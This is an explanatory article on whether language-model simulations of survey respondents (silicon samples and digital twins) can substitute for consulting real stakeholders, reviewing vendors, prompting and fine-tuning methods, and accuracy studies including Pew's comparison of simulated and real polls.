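# Language-model simulations of the public as a substitute for consulting absent stakeholders

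## What is a simulated public, and whom does it replace?

A simulated public is a set of language-model outputs presented as the answers, or the debate, of a human population. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. If that text describes a person and ends with a question for them, the continuation usually reads like the person's answer. An organisation can repeat this a few thousand times with different descriptions and count the answers to produce something that looks much like an opinion poll.

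Companies, charities and election campaigns now use simulated answers where they might otherwise have asked the people concerned. Those people are absent stakeholders, meaning that a decision affects them but the decision-maker has not asked them about it, or cannot. Whether a simulation can stand in for them is a question of both accuracy and authority. Accuracy is whether the simulated answers match what the real people would have said. Authority is whether a decision-maker who has only simulated answers may act as though real people had given them. Even a very accurate simulation could fail to confer any authority.

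A simulated public is made up of synthetic respondents, each a language model prompted to answer as a person with a stated profile. Gligorić gives an example from a dietary recall survey in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*. Her prompt includes a demographic profile, for instance a white woman in her late sixties who weighs between 60 and 70 kg and follows no special diet. It asks the model to describe from memory, in order, everything this person ate and drank over the past day. In her sample output, the model lists sweet tea with lemon (77 g), grilled chicken breast (150 g), an apple (182 g), brown rice (200 g) and other items, as if recalling real meals, though it made them up. With a different question, the same set-up would produce an opinion on tax or hospital waiting times.

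Silicon sampling means generating survey data from many synthetic respondents whose profiles mirror a population. If a tenth of a country's adults are women over 65, so are about a tenth of the profiles. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from the recorded data of one real person. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park and Zou, 2025) describes 1,000 digital twins, each of which pairs a language model with the transcript of a long interview. Researchers can check a digital twin's answer by asking the real person the same question, but they usually can't do this for a profile in a silicon sample because it corresponds to no particular person.

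Simulated deliberation adds a discussion in which the synthetic respondents receive and reply to one another's statements, after which the operator measures their positions again. CVS Health, the American pharmacy and insurance company, says its simulated customers can "debate tradeoffs, and interact with one another over time".

### What consultation is for

A survey puts the same questions to a sample chosen to represent a population. Respondents don't have to learn anything about the subject or talk to each other. In a public consultation, a government or agency publishes a proposal and invites anyone who cares to comment before it decides. Because respondents select themselves, a consultation is a poor guide to majority opinion, but it can reveal facts and objections that the drafters missed, and it creates a record that the agency received them. A citizens' assembly is slower and much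 smaller. Organisers draw members by lot, adjust the group to roughly mirror the population, give it evidence and time for discussion over several days, and then ask for recommendations.

All of these serve two purposes, in different proportions: learning what people think and giving them a say. A minister who could perfectly predict every answer would learn nothing from a survey. But if she relied on her predictions instead, a patient who disliked her plan would have no chance to object, to raise something the questionnaire left out, or to change his mind after hearing the case for it. Elections are the clearest case, since hardly anyone thinks a good enough forecast makes voting unnecessary.

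Some people who work with surveys think they do more than gather information. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages opinion polls, cites the political scientist Sidney Verba for the view that polls do what democracy ideally should, by giving everyone an equal chance to take part. On this view, a random sample is valuable partly because any citizen could have been in it. That may put too much weight on polls, given how rarely a pollster contacts any particular person. And in plenty of research, the people surveyed have no claim to a say. In an example from Mother Jones, a soda company is choosing whether to advertise regular or cherry cola. It owes cola drinkers no vote and only wants to know what will sell, so accuracy is nearly all that matters.

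### Three kinds of absence

Public decisions are harder. Suppose a national health service is about to launch a medical chatbot and has to set its default rules. It must decide how readily the chatbot should send someone to an emergency department rather than advise them to wait, whether to store conversations, who may read them, and whether to train later versions on them. The rules will affect ordinary patients, undocumented migrants who avoid surveys, and people not yet born, and each group is absent for a different reason.

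The service could ask ordinary patients, and if it doesn't, the reason is cost or speed. Gligorić puts a four-week survey at about $20,000. A national health service can afford one such survey, but perhaps not surveys on forty rules in several wordings each, and every redraft would mean another month's wait. These patients are absent because the service chooses not to ask them. Simulations of them are also the easiest to check, because the service can run a benchmark survey of real people and compare their answers with the simulated ones.

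Undocumented migrants are hard to reach. Those who worry that a symptom report could end up with the immigration authorities have good reason to avoid official questionnaires, and the same worry gives them an unusually strong interest in the rule on stored conversations. So the people with most at stake in that rule are plausibly among the least represented in any data that could inform a simulation. The service could still reach some of them through clinics, charities and interviewers they trust, but that would take longer and cost more, and the people who agreed to talk would probably differ from those who didn't.

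Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, so there are no real answers to compare with simulated ones. These people may still inherit the defaults, along with whatever the service has stored about their parents' illnesses.

Vendors tend not to distinguish between these cases. Simile, a Californian start-up, promises insight into "hard to engage groups". Its competitor Aaru claims in *How a simulation works* to represent every population on the globe, however difficult to reach. The groups it names there are wealthy households, policymakers, decision makers and users of GLP-1 drugs (a class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines). CVS Health's example is people with weakened immune systems, according to IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026). These people are mostly busy, few in number or reluctant to talk to researchers, but many of them leave long trails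 of purchases, prescriptions or public statements. Success in simulating rich households is therefore little evidence that a model can simulate people who avoid leaving records. Aaru acknowledges that coverage gaps and bias in its source data are among its models' limits, but it still lists "Unreachable population modeling" among the uses of Seraph, its product for governments.

### Who sells simulated publics, and who buys them

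Most buyers of these simulations so far seem to be companies. Joon Sung Park, the lead researcher on the 1,000 digital twins, founded Simile in 2025 with two Stanford professors and a fourth partner. In July 2026 Simile announced $200 million of new funding at a $2 billion valuation, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Its clients include Deloitte, the financial app Wealthfront and CVS Health, which wanted to know how to get patients to take their medicine. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the investors and clients of Aaru, founded in 2024, include the consultancy EY, McDonald's and Bayer. Aaru's headline valuation reached $1 billion in December 2025 on annual recurring revenue of under $10 million, so investors are mostly betting on future demand.

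Campaigns and lobbyists are a second market. Aaru's political product covers turnout modelling, message testing and donor sentiment. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups of simulated voters. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and his colleagues have proposed conditions for using them. Artificial Societies simulates the government rather than the public, for clients who want to influence it. It builds networks of 200 to 3,500 linked personas representing lawmakers, regulators and civil servants, so that a client can test a position on them.

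In public policy, the best-documented case is the *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), published in March by the American policy organisation Heartland Forward. It reported that 78.8% of Americans supported more federal funding to reduce maternal mortality, and that the public was "ready to act". It also reported that nearly 60% of respondents, or someone close to them, had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The respondents were people simulated by Aaru, so this figure does not count real experiences. A note at the end explained that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) repeated the finding that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, and the editors later updated the story to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm.

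The percentages may or may not be close to the truth, but saying "the public is ready to act" encourages politicians to treat them as a mandate, which a poll can support only if people were actually asked. 50+1 responded by excluding all such results from its averages, including those that mix human and simulated respondents.

AI developers could be another group of users. They write rules for how their models should treat people, such as when to refuse a request or how to handle contested topics, and those rules affect far more people than any firm could interview. A developer that already owns a language model could simulate those people's answers cheaply. Aaru's published list of applications does not include this, though, so it seems safer to treat it as a possible use than as an established market. The health service with its chatbot is in much the same position as these developers.

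### Why they want it

Cost and speed are the first reasons to simulate a public instead of surveying one. EY spent six months surveying 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets, and Aaru says it reran the study in a day. Asking real people is also getting harder. Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, who oppose silicon sampling, concede in The Straits Times' *It's called ‘silicon sampling’ and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* that pollsters struggle to reach people by phone and that web polls are too uncertain. The political scientist James Bisbee told Mother Jones that accurate polling gets harder and more expensive every year, particularly online, where researchers have to filter out bots. As fewer people respond, pollsters must contact more of them to fill a sample and rely more on statistical adjustment to correct for those who are missing.

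Simulation also allows things that a survey doesn't. Harvard's Ash Center mentions immediate follow-up questions and extra data on populations too small to measure well. Artificial Societies says a client can test a sensitive position in secret, without anything "entering the field". A lobbyist might reasonably want that secrecy, but it is close to the opposite of consultation, which at least tells people that a decision is coming.

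Another argument is that asking people is a bad method anyway. Aaru's *What we're doing here* says, "People are poor predictors of their own behavior." Aaru co-founder Ned Koh illustrated this to Roytburg with a question from the EY study, in which 82% of the real respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. Koh puts the real retention rate at 20% to 30%, while Aaru's simulated respondents gave a figure of roughly 40%. If his figures are right, the simulation was well off, but much closer than the survey.

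How much this helps the health service depends on what it wants to know. A good prediction of behaviour may well be more useful than a survey for learning whether patients will follow the chatbot's advice to wait. But to decide whether to keep patients' conversations, the service needs to know what patients think and say about it, because nothing they do later will reveal the correct answer.

### What the accuracy figures mean

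Simile's head of product told the New York Times that the company's responses are between 85% and 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. A CVS Health executive told IT Brew that their accuracy was 85% to 95% compared with traditional studies, but CVS's venture arm has invested in Simile, so the endorsement is not independent. The meaning of "85% accurate" also depends on how accuracy is measured. In Park and Zou's research, the digital twins reproduced people's answers to a long-running American survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated 80% of their own answers, a twin would need to match only 68% of their answers to score 85%.

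The word "twin" also covers simulations built on very different amounts of data about each person. Simile's original panel consisted of 1,000 people who each gave a two-hour interview. CVS Health says that its twins draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants, or about seven per participant.

Aaru's main evidence is its rerun of the EY study, which had a median Spearman correlation of 0.90. Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores the distances between items. If real people split 60/30/10 between three options and simulated people split 45/35/20, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the top option is off by 15 points. A study can therefore score 0.90 overall and still contain a question on which real and simulated respondents differ by 40 points. Aaru's election record is also mixed. Roytburg reports that its simulation of New York's mayoral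 primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count, while Weatherby and Recht note that its simulation of the 2024 presidential election predicted a narrow win for Kamala Harris.

### Supplementing and replacing

A simulation supplements real people when they still supply the answers and it helps with something else, such as finding a confusing question before the survey goes out. It replaces them when nobody asks them. Gallup, which works with Simile, has committed to using simulations as a supplement. Marlar and Ritter say in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that the company will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates or in place of direct measurement in its tracking research. They see a role for simulation in pre-testing questionnaires, exploring new ideas, and modelling responses among hard-to-reach populations.

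That last use can supplement a survey while replacing one group within it. Suppose the health service surveys 2,000 patients but fails to reach any undocumented migrants, so it adds 50 synthetic ones to make the sample match the population. The synthetic responses add about 2% to the survey as a whole, but they entirely replace the responses of undocumented migrants.

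## How is a synthetic respondent made, and does knowing more about a person help?

Suppose the health service wants 50 synthetic migrants to fill the gap in its survey. Someone has to decide who the 50 are, write a description of each, and choose how to turn the model's output into answers. Each of these choices can change the result, and readers can't tell from the final percentages which choices were made.

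### From profile to percentage

The operator starts by choosing profiles. They can copy these from real survey respondents, one profile per person, so that the simulated sample has the same mix of ages, incomes and party loyalties as the real one. Or they can define a group, such as women in their thirties, and generate many respondents from the same description. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) did this for 1,333 groups of Americans across two surveys, with 100 synthetic respondents per group, in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. Neither method works well for undocumented migrants, because there is no good survey to copy from and no reliable count of how many are young, employed or ill.

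The model is then given a persona prompt. One of Kumagae and Kaneko's prompts gives the year as 2017 and describes a man in his forties who was born in the United States and lives there. It lists three answers he has supposedly already given: he would not like unmarried couples as neighbours, he feels quite secure, and he believes in God. It ends with a question about whether he believes in heaven, two numbered options, and an instruction to output only a number. The model itself generated the three earlier answers, which are included to keep the man consistent. Most earlier researchers put each question in a fresh prompt, which leaves only the profile to connect a synthetic respondent's answer about God to its answer about heaven.

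A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the operator can turn these probabilities into the person's answer in two main ways. The first is to sample, which means the software draws one word at random according to the probabilities and records it as the answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7, about 70 of every 100 draws will be "yes". The second is to record the 0.7 directly. This avoids random noise, but it only works for short answers, and the operator has to add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer ("Donald", "donald" and so on).

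Asking a model for one answer at a time over many calls should in theory give the same average as asking for the whole distribution in one call. But repeated sampling can fail badly with models tuned to follow instructions, which include most commercial chatbots. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one such model gave the same answer in all 200 separate calls. When asked for the distribution, the same model correctly gave a 70% to 30% split. An operator who treated the 200 calls as 200 people would have wrongly reported that the public was unanimous. Asking for the distribution avoids this problem, but it produces only an aggregate estimate and no individual respondents.

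A third approach is to let the model write freely and then convert the text into a rating. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a version that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which software compares each free-text reaction with a set of reference statements and places it on a scale. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked products by purchase intent with about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. But ranking products is easier than estimating what share of people would buy one, and public decisions usually depend on that kind of estimate.

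The operator then repeats the process for every profile, weights the results, and adds them up:

share in favour = sum over profiles of (share of the population with that profile × share in favour among people with that profile)

Suppose a model estimates that 70% of patients over 65 and 40% of younger patients support storing chatbot conversations. If a fifth of patients are over 65, weighting by age gives total support of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. Without weighting, the total would reflect the ages of the people who wrote the model's training text, and if only one in twenty of them were over 65, it would be 41.5%. Weighting corrects the mix of people, but if the model's estimates for the two groups are wrong, the total will be wrong too.

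*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies four decisions in making a silicon sample: which model to use, what temperature (how random the draws are) or reasoning effort to set, how much demographic detail to include, and how to present the answer scales. Three options for each would give 81 versions of the same sample. An operator who tried several and published the most convenient one could mislead people without making up any numbers.

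### Demographics only

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters. For each survey participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory covering details such as race, age, gender, ideology, party and churchgoing. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3 would continue the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" with Trump's name or Clinton's.

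They were looking for algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which a model reproduces the pattern of attitudes in a population and its subgroups, and they proposed four criteria for it:

- People can't tell the generated responses from human ones (a "social science Turing test").
- People who read a response can infer key parts of the profile behind it ("backward continuity").
- The response follows naturally from the profile in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
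- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to each other in the same way as in human data ("pattern correspondence").

They set no numerical thresholds, so a model can't strictly pass or fail. To test the first two criteria, they recruited 2,873 people to judge four-word lists describing Democrats or Republicans. The judges thought that humans wrote 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists, a negligible difference. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

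GPT-3's vote totals were fairly close to the survey's in two of the three elections. It estimated Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, against 40.4% among the survey's participants. It estimated Trump's share at 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. GPT-3 also matched the individual votes of 85%, 87% and 89% of participants in those three years. The 2020 election had the least accurate total but the highest rate of individual matches, an early sign that one kind of accuracy can improve while the other gets worse.

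Much of this success probably came from including party and ideology in the backstory. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, whose profiles almost reveal how they voted. Among independents in 2020 it matched 53%, little better than chance. Patients' views on storing chatbot conversations seem more like the independents' votes, since party affiliation does not determine them. Argyle and colleagues cautioned that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

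Demographic labels can still be very useful for simulating group averages. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03 to 0.52, although the results varied a lot from question to question.

### Adding past answers

A more detailed prompt also includes answers the person has already given to a survey. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a national telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. For each person, the model received five demographic facts and answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the distribution of answers in the whole population, which someone simulating a survey instead of running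 one might not have.

The best of three language models predicted 52.1% of the answers exactly. Always guessing the most common answer would have got 46.6%, and a statistical model with only the demographic facts got 47.0%, so demographics alone barely helped. A random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees, got 58.3% with the same facts and answers as the language model. But unlike the language model, it had first trained on about 960 other people's answers to the questions it was predicting.

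Ku and colleagues emphasise that the language model came within about six points of the random forest despite this handicap. That is impressive, but the language model gained 5.5 points over guessing the most common answer, compared with 11.7 for the random forest. They conclude that the accuracy is too low to replace a survey.

Averaged across the three models, accuracy ranged from 67% on which party would best improve welfare to 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Party loyalty largely determines answers to the welfare question. Accuracy on the sovereignty question was low partly because it has 11 possible answers, which makes an exact match harder. But the random forest got 56% on the same question, so the person's other answers contained useful information that the language models failed to use. Safety training might make models hedge on such a sensitive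 subject, but the evidence is weak, because removing that training made one model better at the question and another worse. A simulated public would therefore have been least reliable on sovereignty, which is the central division in Taiwanese politics and so the issue where accuracy mattered most.

### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known digital twins, which were built from interviews with 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke to each participant for about two hours about their life story, family, work and views on society. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games with real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks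 later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the full interview transcript (about 6,500 words on average) in the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

The second round of answers matters because people are inconsistent. If someone gives a different answer two weeks later, it seems unfair to blame the twin for missing the first one. Park and colleagues' original headline figure was therefore a normalised accuracy:

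normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the twin matches ÷ share that the person repeats two weeks later

This is how a match rate of 68% can become a score of 0.85. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that twins given only demographic information already scored about 0.70.

The latest version of the study reruns the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, and reports raw accuracy. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. The last column below shows each result divided by that figure.

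| What the prediction uses | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

A vendor's score of 85% is best compared with the second row, where a "simulation" that gives all 1,052 people the same answer to each question, and so uses no information about any of them, scores 0.75. Demographics close about 5% of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey together close two thirds. Knowing more about a person therefore helps considerably with these questions, but the interview's normalised accuracy of 0.87 overstates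 how much it contributes.

Dividing by people's own consistency also allows scores above 1, so a twin that scores 1 is not necessarily as good as asking the person. Suppose someone would answer "yes" to a question nine times out of ten. The chance that two of her answers agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but a twin that always says "yes" matches her 90% of the time and scores 0.90/0.82 = 1.10.

Interview length seems to matter surprisingly little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With a bullet-point summary in place of the full transcript, accuracy was 68.7%, so the model was mostly using facts about people's lives and opinions, and their way of speaking added little. The researchers estimated that the interviews directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about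 four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

Several of the researchers have a stake in these results. Three co-founded Simile, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. They state that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the initial analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterward. The revised paper still includes clear results showing where the interviews failed to help. In the economic games, where participants decided how much money to share or entrust to others, twins with interviews and survey answers did no better than twins with only demographics, and neither did better than predicting the average choice.

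### Five hundred answers and a new question

Toubia, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University took a different approach to the same goal in *Twin-2K-500* (2025). They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money, classic experiments on bias, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at various prices. Unlike Park and colleagues, they made the whole dataset public so that others could build and test twins with it.

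Their twins scored about 0.72, against 0.82 for people's own consistency, so the normalised accuracy was 0.88. This figure is similar to Park and colleagues' result, but the scoring is more generous because near misses earn partial credit. If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin scores 0.83. Under the scoring Park and colleagues used for survey questions, it would score zero.

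The first test also had no comparison with simpler methods, and it used well-known experiments that may have been in the model's training text. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article.

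Twins with all 500 answers scored 0.748 and twins with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that is not statistically significant. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. So almost nine tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers came from the model's general expectations about people, and the personal data, which took two and a half hours to collect, added very little.

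The twins look somewhat better on correlation than on accuracy. Correlation measures whether people who score higher than others on a question have twins that also score higher. It was 0.20 with the full data, 0.15 with demographics only and 0.08 with no personal information. Personal data clearly helped here, but 0.20 is still low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

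They also compared averages, which most buyers of a simulated public want. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which they calculate is roughly the error of a survey of ten people. A pollster can reduce that error by interviewing more people, but adding more twins would barely help because most of them would be off in the same direction.

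The two groups of researchers reach such different conclusions partly because they calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but had calculated them across questions for each person. Twins that all give the same ratings can correlate well with each person on this measure, because nearly everyone trusts nurses more than advertisers, but they can't tell any two people apart.

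That can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues' latest version includes a test of this problem. Twins with only demographics agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time, so they did capture something individual. They also ran on a newer model than the Columbia twins, which may account for some of the difference.

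The most plausible remaining explanation is how close the new questions were to the old data. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but someone's account of their family, faith and politics still helps predict their answers to a general survey on the same subjects. The questions put to the Columbia twins were often on subjects that their data barely covered. When Park and colleagues tested their own twins on economic games instead of attitudes, the personal data stopped helping there too.

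So a large file on each patient isn't enough by itself for the health service. Ten years of prescriptions might help to predict whether a patient will take a new medicine, but they contain little about whether she would let a company train a chatbot on her symptoms. CVS Health's twins are based on about seven responses per participant, far fewer than the 28 in Taiwan or the 500 at Columbia, so results from two-hour interviews may not carry over to them.

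### Fine-tuning on survey data

The methods described so far put information about the person in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case survey answers. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a freely available model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They trained it on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every participant had been in the test group.

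Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study, when the model was given interviews and survey answers. The fine-tuned model reached only 62.2% with demographics alone, so it still needed detailed personal data. Fine-tuning also required other participants' answers to the questions being predicted. A health service would therefore still have to survey some patients, say 1,000, about storing conversations before it could use this method to estimate the views of others, and it would need detailed data on both groups.

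*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests whether the benefits carry over to new questions, using a model trained on European survey data, without any individual records, and small enough to run on a laptop. It measures error as the share of simulated answers that would have to change for their distribution to match the real one. On the kinds of opinion survey used in its training, the model was off by 6.1%, about the same as two leading commercial models given a few examples in their prompts. On new questions it was off by 4.7%, while the commercial models were off by 3.7% and 3.3%. Its special training therefore gave it no accuracy advantage on unfamiliar questions, though a hospital that doesn't want to send patient data to an outside company might still find it attractive.

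### Correct totals from the wrong people

Most buyers of simulated publics never check individual answers. They compare totals, which can be right even when most of the individual answers are wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients would allow the service to store their conversations and 40 would refuse, and that their twins also split 60 to 40. If the twins of all 40 refusers and 20 of the allowers say yes, and the other 40 twins say no, the twins are wrong about 80 of the 100 patients. This is an extreme case, but assigning 60 yeses and 40 noes at random would still give about 48 patients the wrong answer.

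This may not matter for a simple vote count, but it does when a decision depends on how each person's answers combine. Suppose half of all patients would allow the service both to store their conversations and to train on them, and the other half would allow neither. A simulation could give 50% support for each rule while spreading its synthetic respondents evenly over all four combinations. The service would then conclude that a quarter of patients want storage without training, and might adopt that as a compromise, even though no actual patient wants it.

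Kumagae and Kaneko measured this kind of error. They treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point in space, so that people with similar answers lie close together, and found the nearest synthetic respondent to each real person. They took the distance within which 95% of real people had a synthetic match and divided it by the equivalent distance when real people are matched with other real people. A score of 1 means the synthetic sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would, and higher scores mean some real people have no close synthetic counterpart.

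A second human sample scored 1.00, as it should. The six language models tested scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies. A crude program that draws each answer separately from the real totals, without trying to make a coherent person, did better than all six, scoring 1.16 and 1.25 respectively. A statistical method that also reproduces how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04 and 1.09.

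The comparison somewhat favors the statistical methods, because they drew on the answers of the same people they had to match. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore corrected the language models' answers so that the total for every question matched the human total. Scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.23 but stayed well above 1, so wrong totals were only part of the problem. Even with 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real people, the three models tested at that scale still scored between 1.09 and 1.13.

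This may not fully apply to digital twins, because most of the models were small and the profiles contained at most eight demographic facts plus a few answers the model had made up earlier. Nobody has yet published the same test for twins built from long interviews, which would probably do better. But Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can also predict individuals well and still distort the population, for example by making people's attitudes look more tightly linked than they are.

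### When the twin is wrong about you

Twins' errors can cancel out in a total and still harm the people they misrepresent. For example, a patient might refuse to let the service store her conversations, while her twin agrees. If the service only wants a percentage, another twin may make the opposite mistake, and little harm follows. If it uses the twins to choose a default setting for each patient, it will store her conversations against her wishes, and the opposite mistake will deny another patient a feature he wanted.

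Even the best prompted twins in Park and colleagues' study gave a different answer from their person on about 27 of every 100 questions. People asked again two weeks later differed from their own earlier answers on about 20 of every 100. The gap is only about seven questions, but when a person changes an answer, the new one is still their own, and they may have learned something or thought harder about it in the meantime. The twin's errors don't come from any such change in the person.

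Twins are also less accurate for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues found that twins lean towards what is typical of people with the same demographics. Park and colleagues' most detailed twins agree with the person more often than with a demographic prediction, but only by 3.6 percentage points. A patient whose views are typical for her age, sex and politics will therefore tend to have a fairly accurate twin. A patient who disagrees with most people like her is more likely to be misrepresented, even though consultations are supposed to bring out objections like hers.

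She can't tell from an average accuracy score whether her twin is wrong about the one rule she cares about. The score covers perhaps 150 questions, and a twin can be right about her religion, job and family but wrong about that rule. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation" of a person, because no set of inputs captures someone completely. Unless she can see and correct her twin, she may never learn what was lost. The service could find the error by asking her about the rule, but then it would no longer need the twin's answer.

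## How close do simulated polls come to real ones?

A buyer who only wants percentages can accept errors in individual twins as long as the totals are right. In September 2026, Pew Research Center, a non-profit American polling organisation, published one of the most thorough checks of simulated totals against benchmark surveys.

Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to run digital twins of people who had answered three of its surveys. It simulated 6,700 respondents from January 2026, 3,398 from March and 4,981 from April. Pew left out some of the 8,512 January respondents because of the cost of running the model, so simulation isn't always as cheap as its sellers suggest.

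The profiles were unusually detailed, covering income, county, religious attendance and how each person voted in 2022 and 2024, as well as the usual demographics. Pew added 71 variables from a 2025 survey of political attitudes, such as whether most people can be trusted and whether to consider cutting pensions for future retirees. It also added an "expert reflection" for each twin, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was told to comment on the profile as a social scientist would. One reflection included the inference that a young graduate who was online almost constantly probably came across a wide range of news sources.

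Each twin answered the questions one at a time, in the same order and language as the real person, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. Pew started the March and April simulations the day after the real surveys closed, so opinion had little time to change.

### What an error of 12 points means

Pew reports average absolute error. For a single question, this is the gap between the simulated and real percentages for each answer, ignoring its direction, averaged over the answers:

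average absolute error = sum over answers of |simulated % − real %| ÷ number of answers

In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), for example, 23% of real adults said abortion should be legal in all cases, 37% legal in most, 28% illegal in most and 11% illegal in all. The corresponding figures for the Opus twins were 13%, 49%, 37% and 0%. The gaps are 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, so the average error is 10.5 points.

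The same answers can look much better or worse by other measures. If we merge the two "legal" answers, the twins are at 62% and real people at 60%, an error of only 2 points. With those answers kept separate, 21% of the twins would have to change their answers to reproduce the real split. The study that trained a model on European survey data measured error this second way. Pew's measure also depends on the number of possible answers. On a question with four answers, two populations with no answer in common differ by only 50 points.

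*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated answers to nearly 300 questions differed from Pew's human results by about 12 points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. For comparison, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss the true figure on an evenly split yes-or-no question by about 1.3 points on average. Real surveys have other errors too, but Pew's results would have to be very wrong to explain a 12-point gap.

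### Where Pew's twins went wrong

Errors were larger within some groups, at 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults, compared with 12.5 for white adults. The error in a total can be smaller than the error within a group. One question in Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) was whether the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in its conflict with Iran. Among Republicans, 94% of twins and 65% of real people said it was. Among Democrats, 10% of twins and 19% of real people said so. The total was off by 10 points, but the Republican figure was off by 29.

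The twins also agreed with each other far more than real people did. Of the twins, 98% answered that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, 56 points above the real share. Among real people, 24% thought both countries gained equally, 10% thought the United States gained more, and 19% weren't sure. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the real respondents. The pattern extended to questions about daily life. About 5% of Americans reported sleeping four hours or less a night, but none of the twins did.

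Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) shows that the twins were also too sure and too well informed. On opinion questions that offered a "not sure" option, real people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%, although the prompt made clear that not knowing was realistic. On 13 factual questions, twins were right about 80% of the time and people about half the time. For example, 98% of twins but 52% of people answered correctly that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. Twins that missed the right answer nearly always chose "not sure", whereas people often chose a wrong answer.

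This could easily mislead the health service. Suppose half of its patients don't know that the chatbot stores conversations. A simulation would probably show a well-informed public with settled views, so the service would see no need to explain the rule before asking people about it.

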